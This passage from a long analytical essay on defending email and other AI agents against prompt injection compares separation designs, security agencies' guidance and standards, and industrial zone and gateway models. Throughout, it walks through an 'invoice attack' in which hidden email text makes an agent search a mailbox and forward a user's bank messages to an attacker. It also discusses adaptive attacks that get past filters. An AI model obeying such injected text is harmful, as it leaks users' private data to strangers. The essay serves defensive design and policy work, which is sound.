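In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) go further than the companies and recommend separation as a baseline security requirement for production agents that handle untrusted input. They work at the security company Trend Micro and tested their design on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform.

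The design divides an email assistant into two agents, a reader and an actor. The reader opens the mail and writes a summary. The actor sees only that summary, and only the actor can send messages. In the full design, the summary has fixed fields for the sender, the subject, a short account of the message and any requested actions. Ordinary code searches the summary for email addresses, tool names and typical attack phrases.

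The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which participants wrote emails to make an assistant send unauthorised messages. Cheng and Tsao began with 461,640 submissions. They kept 41,173 that had succeeded in the first phase and removed duplicates, which left 22,899. They ran these against a single OpenClaw agent using GPT-5 mini, then tested their defences against the 649 that worked.

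| Configuration | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
| Single agent with fixed summary fields | 92 | 14.18% |
| Separate reader and actor | 2 | 0.31% |
| Separate reader and actor with fixed summary fields | 0 | 0% |

All 649 attacks succeeded against the single agent only because Cheng and Tsao chose attacks that had already beaten it. The agent resisted about 97% of the larger set they chose from. Models respond somewhat randomly, so some of the 649 would probably fail if tried again on the same agent. The reported 323-fold improvement from separating the agents is therefore likely too high.

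A preselected set of emails is still useful for comparing designs, because all four configurations faced the same ones. Moving the sending tool to another agent helped far more than reformatting the summary. Two attacks succeeded against the separate agents, which is enough to show that hostile text can influence the actor through the reader's summary.

Failed attacks are much weaker evidence than successful ones. The participants wrote their emails to deceive an assistant that both read and sent mail, so they had no reason to write text that would remain in a summary and then persuade a second agent. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they didn't test adaptive attacks. None of the 649 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, and that limit applies only to similar emails.

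The selection may also have removed the attacks most likely to work against the new design. An email that politely asks for a document to be sent to a new address might fail against the single agent but appear in the summary as a requested action. The other 22,250 emails were never tested on the separated agents. Cheng and Tsao estimate a success rate of 0.009% across the whole set for the version without fixed fields, but this assumes that none of those emails would have worked.

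In the full design, injected content reached the summary in 63.7% of cases. The code that searched the summaries recorded suspicious ones but still passed every summary to the actor, so the actor's own judgement helped produce the result of zero successful attacks. Cheng and Tsao therefore go beyond their evidence when they conclude that the defence holds however convincing an attack is. Willison's dual-model pattern would have kept the free text in these summaries away from the actor.

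The study also didn't measure how many legitimate tasks the assistant completed. If the code blocked every summary containing an email address, it would stop many attacks, but it would also block an ordinary message giving a supplier's new contact details. The study supports removing the sending tool from an agent that reads strangers' mail, but it doesn't show that this design is ready to be a baseline for every agent.

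### The four designs against the criteria

| Criterion | Combination rule | Plan-then-execute | Dual-model | Capability-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable definition | Partly. The rule is short, but "sensitive" and "restricted" have no agreed test | No. The name also covers plans that a model revises after reading hostile text | Mostly. The planner never reads untrusted free text | Partly. Systems check labels before calls, but use different labels and rules |
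| Conformance check | Partly. GitHub can test an agent's write permissions automatically | No common check | No common check | Partly. Software can test enforcement but not whether the labels are right |
| Independent implementations | Yes, in different forms | Yes, as research prototypes | Yes, in research and in Agent Framework | Yes, in research and in Microsoft's tools |
| Production use | Yes, in Lockdown Mode and partly in GitHub's workflows | No clear example | Experimental and optional | Experimental and optional |
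| Outside attackers | Some, including GitLost | Few. Designers ran most of the tests | Some. Academic teams attacked versions of CaMeL | Few. Those teams left out the data-flow policies |
| Known costs | Lost features are visible, but lost tasks are seldom measured | Benchmarks show large losses on some tasks | Benchmarks show losses that vary widely between models | Benchmarks cover completed tasks better than the work of labelling and writing policies |

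The combination rule is closest to general use, mainly because developers can apply it by removing a tool or a permission. But the products that follow it use narrow versions. GitHub's script tests one permission in one company's system, and Lockdown Mode removes many of the features that make ChatGPT an agent. Neither provides a general test for Meta's three properties.

In this table, Chrome doesn't count as production use of the dual-model pattern because its planner reads untrusted pages. If an authority accepted a vendor's claim that the pattern inspired its product as proof of conformity, Chrome could pass without the pattern's defining protection. A usable definition would have to specify which content each model may read.

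An assessor could use that definition to build a simple check for plan-then-execute and dual-model designs. They could put a unique phrase in an email, run the agent, and search everything the planner received for the phrase. A match would prove that untrusted text had reached the planner. The search could miss text that a quarantined model had reworded, so the assessor would also need to inspect the code that connects the models.

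In a capability-based design, the same test could also show whether the email keeps its label and whether that label blocks a forbidden call.

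## What current guidance asks for

Since 2025, security agencies and standards bodies have published a good deal of advice on AI agents, mostly that developers should limit an agent's permissions. This is the older principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the permissions its job requires.

The email assistant can satisfy least privilege without separation and still be vulnerable to the invoice attack, because its job requires it to search the mailbox and send messages. A separation rule would either remove those tools after the assistant reads a stranger's email, or keep the email away from the part of the assistant that uses the tools.

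### The NCSC's maxim

The NCSC post of December 2025 comes closest to stating such a rule. In it, David C calls language models inherently confusable and tells developers to focus more on deterministic safeguards than on keeping hostile text out. These safeguards are limits that ordinary code enforces without consulting a language model. For designs, he refers developers to the CaMeL paper and to the six patterns from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents*.

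He then repeats an approach he calls "attractively simple", which came out of a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this approach, when a language model processes information from a party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". In his example, developers shouldn't give privileged tools to a model that is reading email from random outsiders, because nobody would give those outsiders access to the tools.

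In symbols, suppose that P(x) is the set of things that person x may do. A model that works for user u and has read text by authors a₁ to aₙ may then do only what is in

P(u) ∩ P(a₁) ∩ … ∩ P(aₙ).

In the invoice attack, the user is allowed to search the mailbox and send messages from it, but the attacker is not. The model loses both tools once it has read the invoice, so the hidden paragraph can't cause it to search the mailbox or send messages.

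The maxim is more flexible than a fence because different authors have different privileges. If the email came from a colleague who can open the budget file but not the payroll, the assistant could still open the budget. In the attack on GitHub's connector, a fence that withdrew the pull-request tool also stopped the agent from dealing with the issues. Under the maxim, the agent would lose access to the private repositories instead. Many public repositories let any outsider propose a change, so the agent could often keep the pull-request tool and finish the task.

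*Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, similarly recommends that the functions a model can use change with the nature of the data it receives. Its wording is looser because it doesn't specify how to decide which functions remain available.

### What the maxim leaves open

A drafter who wanted to turn the maxim into a provision would have to settle several points that a blog post can leave alone.

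One problem is that a literal reading of the provision would let the model keep its browser after it reads a stranger's email, since a stranger is free to fetch any public web page. The model could then leak private data that was already in its context, as with Dongol's middle fence. To prevent this, the provision would have to require either clearing that data before the model reads the email or withdrawing the browser as well.

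The drafter would also have to state how long the tools stay dropped. As with a fence, they should come back only in a new session.

It can also be unclear who the party is, since a friend may forward a stranger's text. A cautious rule would apply the privileges of the least trusted person who could have written any part of the message, which for most mailboxes means a stranger.

Finally, the maxim applies to a model that processes information, not to the whole agent. It therefore allows the dual-model pattern, in which the planner keeps its tools because it never reads the email. But for the same reason, it covers control flow and not data flow, so a provision would need something like capability tags to keep the budget from being sent to a false address for Bob.

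The post is advice for security professionals on a government website. It isn't presented as a standard, so these gaps aren't faults in it, and no assessor can certify a product against it.

### Roles in the Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint advice on agents, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It is the most detailed of the official texts, and much of its vocabulary resembles that of the separation designs. The agencies recommend that developers:

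- separate agents for different functions, with strict boundaries and controls on what one agent hands to another;
- codify a separation of duties through roles "such as 'Orchestrator', 'Reader' and 'Actuator'";
- define explicit control flows that keep an agent within authorised objectives and actions;
- isolate agents from one another, with high-risk agents in domains of their own.

The agencies name the three roles, without defining them, in a list of advice about third-party components. The roles look promising because they resemble the reader and actor in Cheng and Tsao's email assistant, but the agencies don't specify that the Reader should be the only agent to see untrusted content, or that it should have no privileged tools.

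Two different email assistants could therefore follow the advice. In one, the Orchestrator fixes its plan first and accepts only a date or a yes-or-no answer from the Reader. In the other, the Reader sends the Orchestrator a free-text summary of each email, and the Orchestrator uses the summary to decide what the Actuator should do. The second assistant has all three roles, with boundaries between them, but the hidden paragraph can still reach the Orchestrator. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this problem with agents that each ran CaMeL.

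Dividing agents by function may not keep untrusted content apart from privileged actions. For example, a company could have one agent for billing and another for refunds, each of which reads customers' emails and has its own payment tool. An attacker could misuse either agent by sending it a hostile email.

The agencies address trust in content separately, under "Controlled context", where they write that "LLM agents should consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions". To do this, they recommend a prompt with a clear hierarchy of instructions. So the agencies assign roles by function and leave the model to judge which content to trust. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on prompting defences give good reason to doubt the model's judgement.

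The same gap appears in the other recommendations. The explicit control flow they call for could be a plan fixed before the agent opens any email, or it could be a list of permitted tools, which gives weaker protection. The agencies also want systems to restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, but sending an email is expected behavior for an email assistant and would not trigger the restriction. The NCSC's maxim would restrict permissions earlier, when the model reads the email.

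One of the agencies' recommendations, that a person approve actions where mistakes could do serious harm, would probably stop the invoice attack. Their examples of such actions include network egress (sending data out of the network). They say designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. If sending an email counts as egress, this requirement resembles the [AB] version of Meta's assistant. It applies whatever the agent has read, so it would also interrupt the user to approve messages that no stranger had influenced.

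The NCSC co-wrote this guidance five months after David C's post, but the guidance includes neither the maxim nor the two architecture papers. David C is wary of filters that block known attack phrases, since an attacker can always reword the phrases, while the joint guidance recommends prompt injection filters among its input controls. The guidance describes such controls as a partial mitigation, so the two texts differ in emphasis but don't contradict each other.

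### Low-risk tasks only

The Five Eyes agencies also say that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

Read strictly, this advice does more than any separation design. Opening messages from the user's bank is a sensitive task, so the organisation shouldn't deploy an assistant that can do it. In terms of the Rule of Two, the advice removes [B] for every agent. That would prevent most of the serious harm from an injection, and it needs no new software.

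The rest of the document is hard to read that strictly, though. The agencies first note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Later they recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. An organisation that kept to low-risk tasks would have little use for either recommendation. The agencies seem to expect many organisations to go further than the advice allows, and those organisations most need to know which content each agent may read.

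The agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to plan for it, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They warn that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security and system architectures reliably. An authority that shared this view would have trouble enforcing a design requirement, although some parts of a design, such as an agent's write permissions, are easier to check than the agent's overall security.

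The document has no legal force of its own. Its disclaimer describes the material as general and not legal advice, and nearly all of the technical measures appear under "Recommended best practices". The agencies use their firmest language in the conclusion, where they call governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites", without including separation in that list.

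### "Shall" in the European standard

By contrast, many provisions in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) use "shall", so a company can't claim conformity without meeting them. This European Standard, EN 304 223, succeeds TS 104 223, the technical specification with which David C aligned his advice. ETSI published the specification in April 2025 and adopted the standard on 8 December, the day the NCSC post appeared.

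Provision 5.1.2-6 comes closest to requiring separation. If an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, developers and operators must ensure that its permissions on other systems "are only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". This is the principle of least privilege, which would rule out an email assistant that could also edit the company's payroll, but not one that reads strangers' mail and can send messages, since both are part of its function. The risk assessment might lead a careful developer to separate the two, but a less careful one might record the risk and accept it, because the standard lets operators weigh the cost of a control against their tolerance for risk.

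Provision 5.2.2-3 does use the word "separation", but it concerns the environments where developers build and tune models. Its purpose is to keep non-public training data out of other environments.

ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection once, in the introduction, as one of the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software. The provision on threat modelling gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as its examples, which are attacks on training data or attempts to recover it. Another provision recommends that developers check whether a model's outputs give operators or end-users unintended influence over the system, but it doesn't mention third parties, such as someone who sends an email that the system reads.

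A broader provision, 5.1.2-2, might still cover the invoice attack. It requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. A hidden paragraph in an email fits that definition well enough, so 5.1.2-2 would already apply to prompt injection as an outcome-based requirement.

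The word "withstand" is hard to apply because ETSI's provision specifies no success rate, type of attacker or test for deciding whether a product complies. A developer could cite good results against a fixed list of known attacks. An assessor could insist on an adaptive attack, but the provision doesn't require one. An assessor would have to look in TS 104 216, ETSI's companion document on conformance assessment, for anything more precise.

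The standard also isn't written with agents in mind. It defines an AI system by its outputs, such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions, and has no provisions specifically about tool calls.

EN 304 223 is a European Standard, which carries more institutional weight than a specification. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the entry from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists "None" under directives or regulations, so it records no European law that the standard supports. Companies must follow the standard's "shall" provisions only if they have promised a customer to conform.

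### Optional patterns in Germany

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has issued two relevant documents. It wrote the first with ANSSI, the French cyber security agency. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) reported the paper's release in August 2025. The paper applies zero trust to LLM design. Zero trust is a security approach in which no user or component is trusted just because of where it sits in a network.

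In its summary, ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) emphasizes limiting the system's access rights, making its decisions transparent and having people supervise critical ones. These measures are more conventional than separation, though zero trust could be a natural basis for separation too, since an agent that trusted nothing by default would not act on a stranger's email. ANSSI describes the paper's aim as raising awareness among IT professionals, which places it at the weakest level of force.

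The BSI's other document, announced in November 2025, is a guide to countering evasion attacks, which include malicious instructions hidden in websites, emails or code files (The Decoder, *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*). The guide covers pre-trained language models that companies and public authorities have decided to operate (Security Affairs, *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*).

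A notice about the guide, *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), describes countermeasures that developers build in, as well as design patterns for a robust architecture. ayedo's *BSI*, a blog post by a cloud company, names separation designs among these patterns, including the dual-model pattern and plan-then-execute.

The BSI guide leaves the choice of measures open. According to Ayedo, the BSI wants developers to analyse their risks systematically and draw up a checklist, and it suggests baseline measures such as minimising the privileges of a model's actions, labelling data and actions, and structuring prompts. Beyond that, the selection depends on the use case, the available resources and the risk that the organisation is prepared to accept. An authority could follow this process, decide against plan-then-execute because it would leave the agent unable to do too many tasks, and still have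 followed the guide. The BSI also cautions that "there is no single bullet proof solution" for these attacks, which is a fair reason not to prescribe one.

### Tool-call rules from SANS and AWS

Companies and training bodies have also begun to write guidance, some of it blunter than official guidance. In September 2026, Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* described advice for companies that already have agents running or in development. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, wrote the advice with three AWS security specialists.

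Their principle is that "the model is never the control". Prompts can't protect data, because someone can get the model to ignore them. A policy engine, ordinary software that applies written rules, should check every tool call and refuse it unless a rule permits it. They call this default-deny design the most critical architectural pattern for agents. High-impact actions should go to a person no matter how confident the system is, but low-impact ones can run unattended if its confidence is high.

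Default-deny enforces a decision outside the model, as all the separation designs do, but it doesn't specify what the decision should depend on. A rule that lets the email assistant send messages would also let it send the bank's messages to the attacker, unless the rule checked the recipient or the origin of the request. Another recommended measure restricts each search to what the user has permission to see. This helps protect a company from employees who snoop, but it doesn't help in the invoice attack, because the user has permission to see the messages that the attacker wants.

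The guidance comes closer to asking for separation in its discussion of the lethal trifecta, the combination of sensitive data, untrusted content and external communication. Rittenhouse writes in *Agentic security*, his AWS post about the guidance, that designs that keep any single component from combining all three "reduce that risk substantially". He describes the benefit of such designs but doesn't require them.

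Meta counts properties within a session, while AWS applies its rule to each component. A company could therefore satisfy the AWS version by giving the untrusted content to one agent, the private data to a second and the sending tool to a third, because no component would hold all three. But if the first agent could pass free text to the second, and the second to the third, a hostile email could still set off the whole sequence. To prevent that, the rule would have to cover messages between components as well as the tools each one holds.

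### No mandatory text among those compared

| Text | Force | Does it name separation of untrusted content? | Closest wording | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David C, for the NCSC | Advice in a blog post | Yes, in the maxim | Don't give privileged tools to a model that is reading strangers' email | Language-model systems, especially those that call tools |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Joint advice | Partly. Roles follow function, not the trust of content | Recommends separate agents, roles and explicit control flows | Agents based on language models |
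| ETSI | Voluntary European Standard | No | Permissions "shall" be limited to what functionality requires | AI systems in general |
| ANSSI and the BSI | Paper to raise awareness | Not among the measures in ANSSI's summary | Recommends limited access rights | Language-model systems |
| BSI guide to evasion attacks, as ayedo describes it | Advice with a checklist | Yes, as optional patterns | Suggests a baseline and leaves the selection to the organisation | Pre-trained language models in companies and public authorities |
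| SANS and AWS | Industry guidance | Partly, for each component | Keeping the three capabilities apart reduces risk | Agents in use or under development |

None of these texts requires AI agents to keep untrusted content apart from privileged actions. The table doesn't cover the control overlays from NIST (the US standards institute), Singapore's guidance on agents, or the list of agent risks from OWASP (a non-profit software security group), so it doesn't rule out a stricter requirement elsewhere.

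Among the texts covered here, only a blog post and an optional list of patterns explicitly set out the separation of untrusted content from privileged actions. EN 304 223, the only text with "shall" provisions, requires least privilege and an ability to withstand attacks, which it doesn't define. A customer who wrote it into a contract today could hold the supplier to limited permissions, a documented risk assessment and security testing before release. To keep strangers' email away from the agent's sending tool as well, the customer would need to add a separate clause.

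## Industrial zones and cross-domain gateways as models for agents

A customer drafting such a clause could borrow from industrial security and defence. Operators of factories and power stations divide their equipment into zones and control every connection between them. Defence and intelligence organisations put gateways between networks they trust to different degrees. In both cases, the operator assumes that one side of a boundary may be hostile and doesn't rely on the system on the other side to recognise an attack.

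### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443 is a series of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) on the security of industrial control systems, meaning the sensors, controllers and computers that run a plant. Its part on system design, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), defines a zone as a group of assets with common security requirements. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connects zones. The plant's owner has to:

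1. define the system, its perimeter and every point of access;
2. estimate the worst that an attacker could do by compromising it;
3. divide it into zones and conduits;
4. study the threats, weaknesses and possible consequences for each zone and conduit, if the initial risk is higher than the organisation tolerates;
5. set a target security level for each one, and add protections until the remaining risk is tolerable;
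6. get approval from the managers responsible for the plant.

A security level, from 1 to 4, measures confidence that a zone or conduit is free from vulnerabilities and works as intended. A waterworks might set a high target level for the zone that controls chlorine dosing and a low one for the zone that prints reports. The owner then compares each target with the levels that available products can provide.

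The standard requires a partition but leaves most of its form to the owner, who may group assets by importance, function, location or the access they need. It does require control equipment and business systems to be in separate zones. Safety equipment also needs its own zone, or else the whole zone containing it counts as safety-related. The standard only recommends separating wireless devices, visiting laptops and machines that connect from outside. IEC explains that there is "no simple recipe", because plants face different threats and their owners tolerate different amounts of risk. Maximillian Kon, who runs WisePlant, warns in ISAGCA's *How to Define Zones and Conduits* that many people stop at the initial partition, although the detailed assessment should produce a better one.

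This method helps secure an email assistant only if the company treats each model context, tool and data store as a separate asset. A company could also follow the method by putting the whole assistant in a zone with its other office software, drawing conduits to the mail server and the internet, and recording the risk. But the hidden paragraph in the invoice email would still reach a model that can send email, because no boundary would separate the model from the sending tool.

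The NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written in 2026 with partners from six other countries, comes closer to a rule about which systems may act. Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment. The agencies want monitoring, analytics and business systems to have no direct control over OT. An AI agent that reads maintenance logs and suggests repairs would presumably count as an analytics system, so it could report a faulty pump but not switch it off. The agencies call their principles goals, not minimum requirements.

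### Administering a system from the machine that reads the mail

An undivided email assistant also repeats a mistake that human administrators make. The NCSC's *Security Architecture Anti-patterns* uses the term "browse-up" for administering a system from a device that is less trustworthy than the system itself. Any device used to browse the web or read external email counts as untrusted, so an administrator who manages servers from the same processing context in which they read external email is browsing up. The remedy, "browse-down", is to use a device that is at least as trustworthy as the system it controls.

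If t(x) is the trust that x deserves, browse-down requires

t(controller) ≥ t(system under control).

In an agent, the controller is whatever the planning model has in its context, and that context deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy text in it:

t(context) = min{t(text₁), …, t(textₙ)}.

Once the planner has read a stranger's email, it should be trusted no more than the stranger and should no longer control the user's mailbox. David C's maxim about dropping privileges leads to much the same result, but security staff already apply the older rule to people. A company that forbids its administrators to read outside mail while logged in to a server can therefore use the same reasoning to justify dividing its agents.

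### How a gateway imports a file

A cross-domain solution is a set of controls for moving data between networks with different levels of trust. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Introduction to Cross Domain Solutions* (2025), it blocks every flow by default, so its owner has to permit each one. A typical use is transferring fixed-format messages between government and military systems.

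The NCSC has a pattern for importing information from an untrusted source without also importing malware. A ministry that wanted to bring a PDF from the internet into a secret network could follow it like this:

1. **Transformation.** Software converts the PDF into a much simpler format, such as a grid of pixels for each page.
2. **Protocol break.** One component receives the data and extracts the content. Another sends that content onward over a new connection, so an attack hidden in the original connection goes no further. Nexor's *Secure Delivery of a Payload* names these components the catcher and the thrower.
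3. **One-way link.** The data passes through a data diode, a piece of hardware that physically allows travel in only one direction.
4. **Verification.** A separate component checks that what arrives has exactly the simple format, and rejects anything else.

The conversion software has to open the hostile PDF, so an attacker may well take control of it. The ministry doesn't need to trust the software, because the verifier never opens the PDF. It handles only the simple format, and its code can be small enough to check thoroughly. David Tutin of Glasswall, a company that sells such products, calls this approach "transform and verify" and describes a version in which software transforms the file and programmable chips verify the result. Chromium's conversion of PNG images works on the same principle, without the special hardware.

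With one-way links, the owner must also build separate paths for incoming and outgoing data. According to the information security manual of New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), this makes it much harder for an attacker to use one path both to launch an attack and to take information out. In the invoice attack, the attacker used the mailbox for both.

A diode is not enough by itself. Under the NCSC's principles for operational technology, a system isn't cross-domain if untrusted content passes through a diode and software on the trusted side then tries to make it safe, because the content can attack that software. The NCSC expects hardware to check the content's structure first. It also describes as an anti-pattern the use of a diode in each direction with software on the trusted side processing the content and managing the exchange. Many multi-agent designs look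 similar. In Cheng and Tsao's email assistant, for instance, the reader's summary travelled one way, but a language model on the trusted side still had to interpret it.

### British and American requirements for gateways

Britain's NCSC used to assess gateways against 13 principles, each describing a protection against one type of attack, as UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* reported. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), published in May, describes cross-domain as a way to understand and reduce the risks in an organisation's data flows, "not just a single appliance" between networks. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the agency now thinks in terms of a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves. The new guidance largely replaces the 13 principles for new designs,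 and the agency is gradually retiring its import and export patterns. A rule for agents copied from the import pattern today would therefore rest on a text the NCSC plans to replace, although the idea of transforming and verifying data may well survive.

The NCSC intends the guidance for organisations that expect targeted attacks and would suffer great harm from one. It assumes attackers who can find or buy unknown software flaws and use several in a row. Special hardware makes sense against such attackers, but for an ordinary email assistant, a short program in a memory-safe language could probably do the verifying, because the language model is the weakest component.

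The United States has firmer requirements. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the office of that name maintains the security requirements for gateways the US government uses and oversees their testing. CSIAC (2024), a US defence information centre, identifies the main document as version 4.1 of the Raise the Bar baseline, from July 2022. The vendor Green Hills Software says a White House memorandum of January 2022 required agencies with gateways on national security systems to report their progress towards compliance. So a government can require a separation design and run a testing programme for it. But these gateways are specialised products, and their owners decide in advance which kinds of data will cross.

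### The email assistant in three zones

The email assistant could have a reading zone, a planning zone and an acting zone. The reading zone contains a quarantined model without tools, and the program starts a fresh copy for each message. The planning zone contains the privileged model and the user's request to go through the new mail and answer anything simple. The acting zone contains the mailbox, the calendar, the supplier records and the sending tool, all run by ordinary code. A small program, the gateway, guards each conduit.

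| From | To | What may cross | What the gateway checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Planning zone | The request | The user has logged in |
| Mailbox | Reading zone | One new message | Nothing else from the mailbox goes with it |
| Reading zone | Planning zone | One of four labels: invoice query, meeting request, no reply needed, anything else | The label is on the list |
| Reading zone | Acting zone | An eight-digit invoice number or a date | The format is right, and the invoice belongs to the supplier who wrote |
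| Planning zone | Acting zone | A message number and one of a few planned actions | The action is in the plan |
| Acting zone | Planning zone | "Done", "refused" or "failed" | No other text goes with it |
| Acting zone | Outside | A standard reply with the blanks filled in | The recipient's address is already on file |

The check on invoice numbers covers a relation between values as well as the format of one value. If it covered only the format, a stranger could send a correctly formatted number and learn the status of somebody else's invoice. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, a paper from the US defence research agency DARPA, Bratus recommends listing all such relations and using a formal model to generate the checking code automatically.

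The invoice attack would now run as follows:

1. The reading model receives the email, hidden paragraph included, and is completely deceived.
2. It has no search tool, so it can't look for the bank's messages.
3. It writes an instruction to forward them. The gateway finds that this isn't one of the four labels, rejects it and leaves the message for the user.
4. Suppose the model instead answers "invoice query" and gives a real invoice number that belongs to another supplier. The gateway compares the number with the sender's record and refuses.

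The attacker can still get a message mislabelled, for example as "no reply needed", and the user may then overlook a real question. But the planner receives one of four labels whatever the email contains, and developers can test the plan with each one.

The reading zone can have a low target security level because it holds a single message and can't act, while the gateways and the acting zone need the highest. Developers would also struggle to justify a high target for the reading zone. They would need confidence that a model works as intended while it reads hostile text, and the adaptive attacks on twelve defences give little reason for that confidence. A different risk assessment could produce different zones. For example, a company that also paid its suppliers through the assistant might give payments their own zone.

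The agent loses a lot of function. A new supplier who asks which entrance to use gets no answer, because the developers didn't foresee the question and the supplier's address isn't on file. The developers could let the reading model write a free-text reply, which the acting zone would send back to the sender without showing it to any other model. No secrets would leak, since the reading model has seen only that one message. But the sender could dictate a reply in the user's name, such as an acceptance of a contract, so the user would have to approve each reply.

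### What a gateway can verify

The email assistant works safely in three zones because only labels, numbers and dates cross into the zones that matter. Suppose a conduit has to carry something else. Let A be the set of texts that the gateway accepts, and H the set of texts that would make the receiving model do something harmful. The gateway protects the model if

A ∩ H = ∅.

For a date in the next five years, A has 1,826 members, few enough for a developer to print out. A 100-character message has 27¹⁰⁰ possible values, about 10¹⁴³, even if it uses only lower-case letters and spaces.

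The obstacle is H, not the size of A. A gateway can accept any pixel grid, even though the number of possible grids far exceeds the size of A, because the program that displays pixels treats them all alike. But nobody can specify which texts will mislead a language model. That depends on the model, its task and everything else in its context, and it may change when the developer installs an update.

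Converting files to another format doesn't solve this either. The GCSB manual recommends turning Word documents into PDFs and slides into JPEG images, since this separates the data from the presentation format and often removes or disrupts hidden code. But a prompt injection is part of the data, so its words survive the conversion, and a model that can read images can follow them. Converting an email into an image would at least remove white text on a white background, which might be worth doing because most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages were invisible to human readers. However, an attacker who knew about the conversion would use visible text instead.

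American gateways add redundancy. Forcepoint's *Does Your Transfer Guard Raise The Bar?*, a vendor's brochure, describes a method that uses two independent filters for each type of data. For a file format, an attacker would need to find flaws in two separately written programs. For free text, both filters would have to guess at the meaning. Suppose each misses one hostile text in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only 1% of hostile texts get past both. But an attacker who could make 800 independent attempts, as many as Nasr and colleagues allowed their search attack, would succeed at least once with probability

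1 − 0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 99.97%.

Real attempts are not independent, and a real attacker may not get 800 of them. A search that learns from failed attempts would probably need fewer.

Even narrow fields need careful checks. The NCSC recommends accepting only known good structures and values, and it warns about content inside other content. For example, text encoded in base64, which represents any data as letters and digits, could pass a check on length and characters, so the agency advises decoding the value and checking what is inside. An invoice reference that could be any string of 40 letters and digits could hide an instruction that a model might decode, whereas a reference of eight digits has no room for one.

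Developers who must let free text through can still limit its length, as Hu and colleagues did with Twin Agent's hints, but the receiving model then has to evaluate the text that gets through.

### Connections that change with each task

Industrial zones suit systems that do the same thing every day. The NCSC gives the example of a sensor that is allowed to communicate with its own controller and nothing else in its zone. An engineer can define that connection once, and it may stay valid for years.

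Within half an hour, an assistant might book a hotel, send Bob the budget, and compare a supplier's contract with the user's notes. Booking the hotel alone connects web pages to the calendar and a payment tool. Ten tools and data stores have 90 possible one-way connections between them. A company that permanently permits every connection some task might need will permit most of the 90, so the zones will separate very little.

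The operational technology principles include a partial answer, just-in-time access, which opens a connection only when someone needs it and closes it afterwards. For an agent, software could choose from a set of approved drawings. A hotel booking would open one group of conduits, and sending a document would open another. The software would have to base its choice on the user's request alone, before any model reads untrusted content, as in plan-then-execute. Management approval, IEC's final step, would then cover the whole set of drawings, because managers can't approve a new drawing for each request.

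The program would have to start each task with new model contexts, because closing a conduit doesn't remove text that has already crossed it.

Each drawing also needs its own formats and checks. The NCSC advises against building a special connection for each purpose, because each one adds a possible weakness and makes the whole system harder to monitor. Developers of a general assistant would therefore have to choose between having too few drawings for the assistant to handle many requests and having too many to review properly.

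### When two zones need the same document

Plants also need some data on both sides of a boundary. For example, the business side may want data from the historian, a database of the plant's measurements, for billing or planning. The NCSC recommends copying the historian through a one-way link to a buffer network, where business systems can query the copy without connecting to the plant or affecting the original. This works because the measurements flow outwards, from the more trusted side.

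An assistant usually needs to take in documents from outside. Suppose a supplier sends Alice a contract and she wants to forward it to her lawyer. The acting zone can attach the file without any model in that zone reading it. If she wants the cancellation date in her calendar, the reading zone can pass the date through the gateway, again without a model in the acting zone reading the contract.

If Alice asks the assistant to propose better terms and then carry out whatever she and the supplier agree, the planner has to understand the contract. Copying the text into the planning zone would also copy any hidden instructions. A summary from the reading zone is also free text, which the gateway can't verify. Shared documents are difficult too, because once the assistant inserts Alice's trusted paragraph into a file the supplier can edit, the whole file belongs back in the reading zone.

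None of the three zones is suitable for writing a reply that draws on private notes. The reading model can't safely receive the notes, as in Dongol's dual-model example, and the planner can't safely receive the email. The developers could add a drafting zone that receives both, has no tools, and can send its output only to Alice's screen. Alice would then be the gateway, and she would have to notice if a fluent, polite draft revealed to the supplier the highest price she would pay.

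## Who would have to build the separation

A power station's owner can divide it into zones and decide what crosses between them. But an agent's parts often come from several companies, and the person who combines them may be a customer with no technical training. A rule that requires separation therefore has to specify who builds each part of the separation.

### Six parties and six tasks

Up to six parties have a hand in a working agent:

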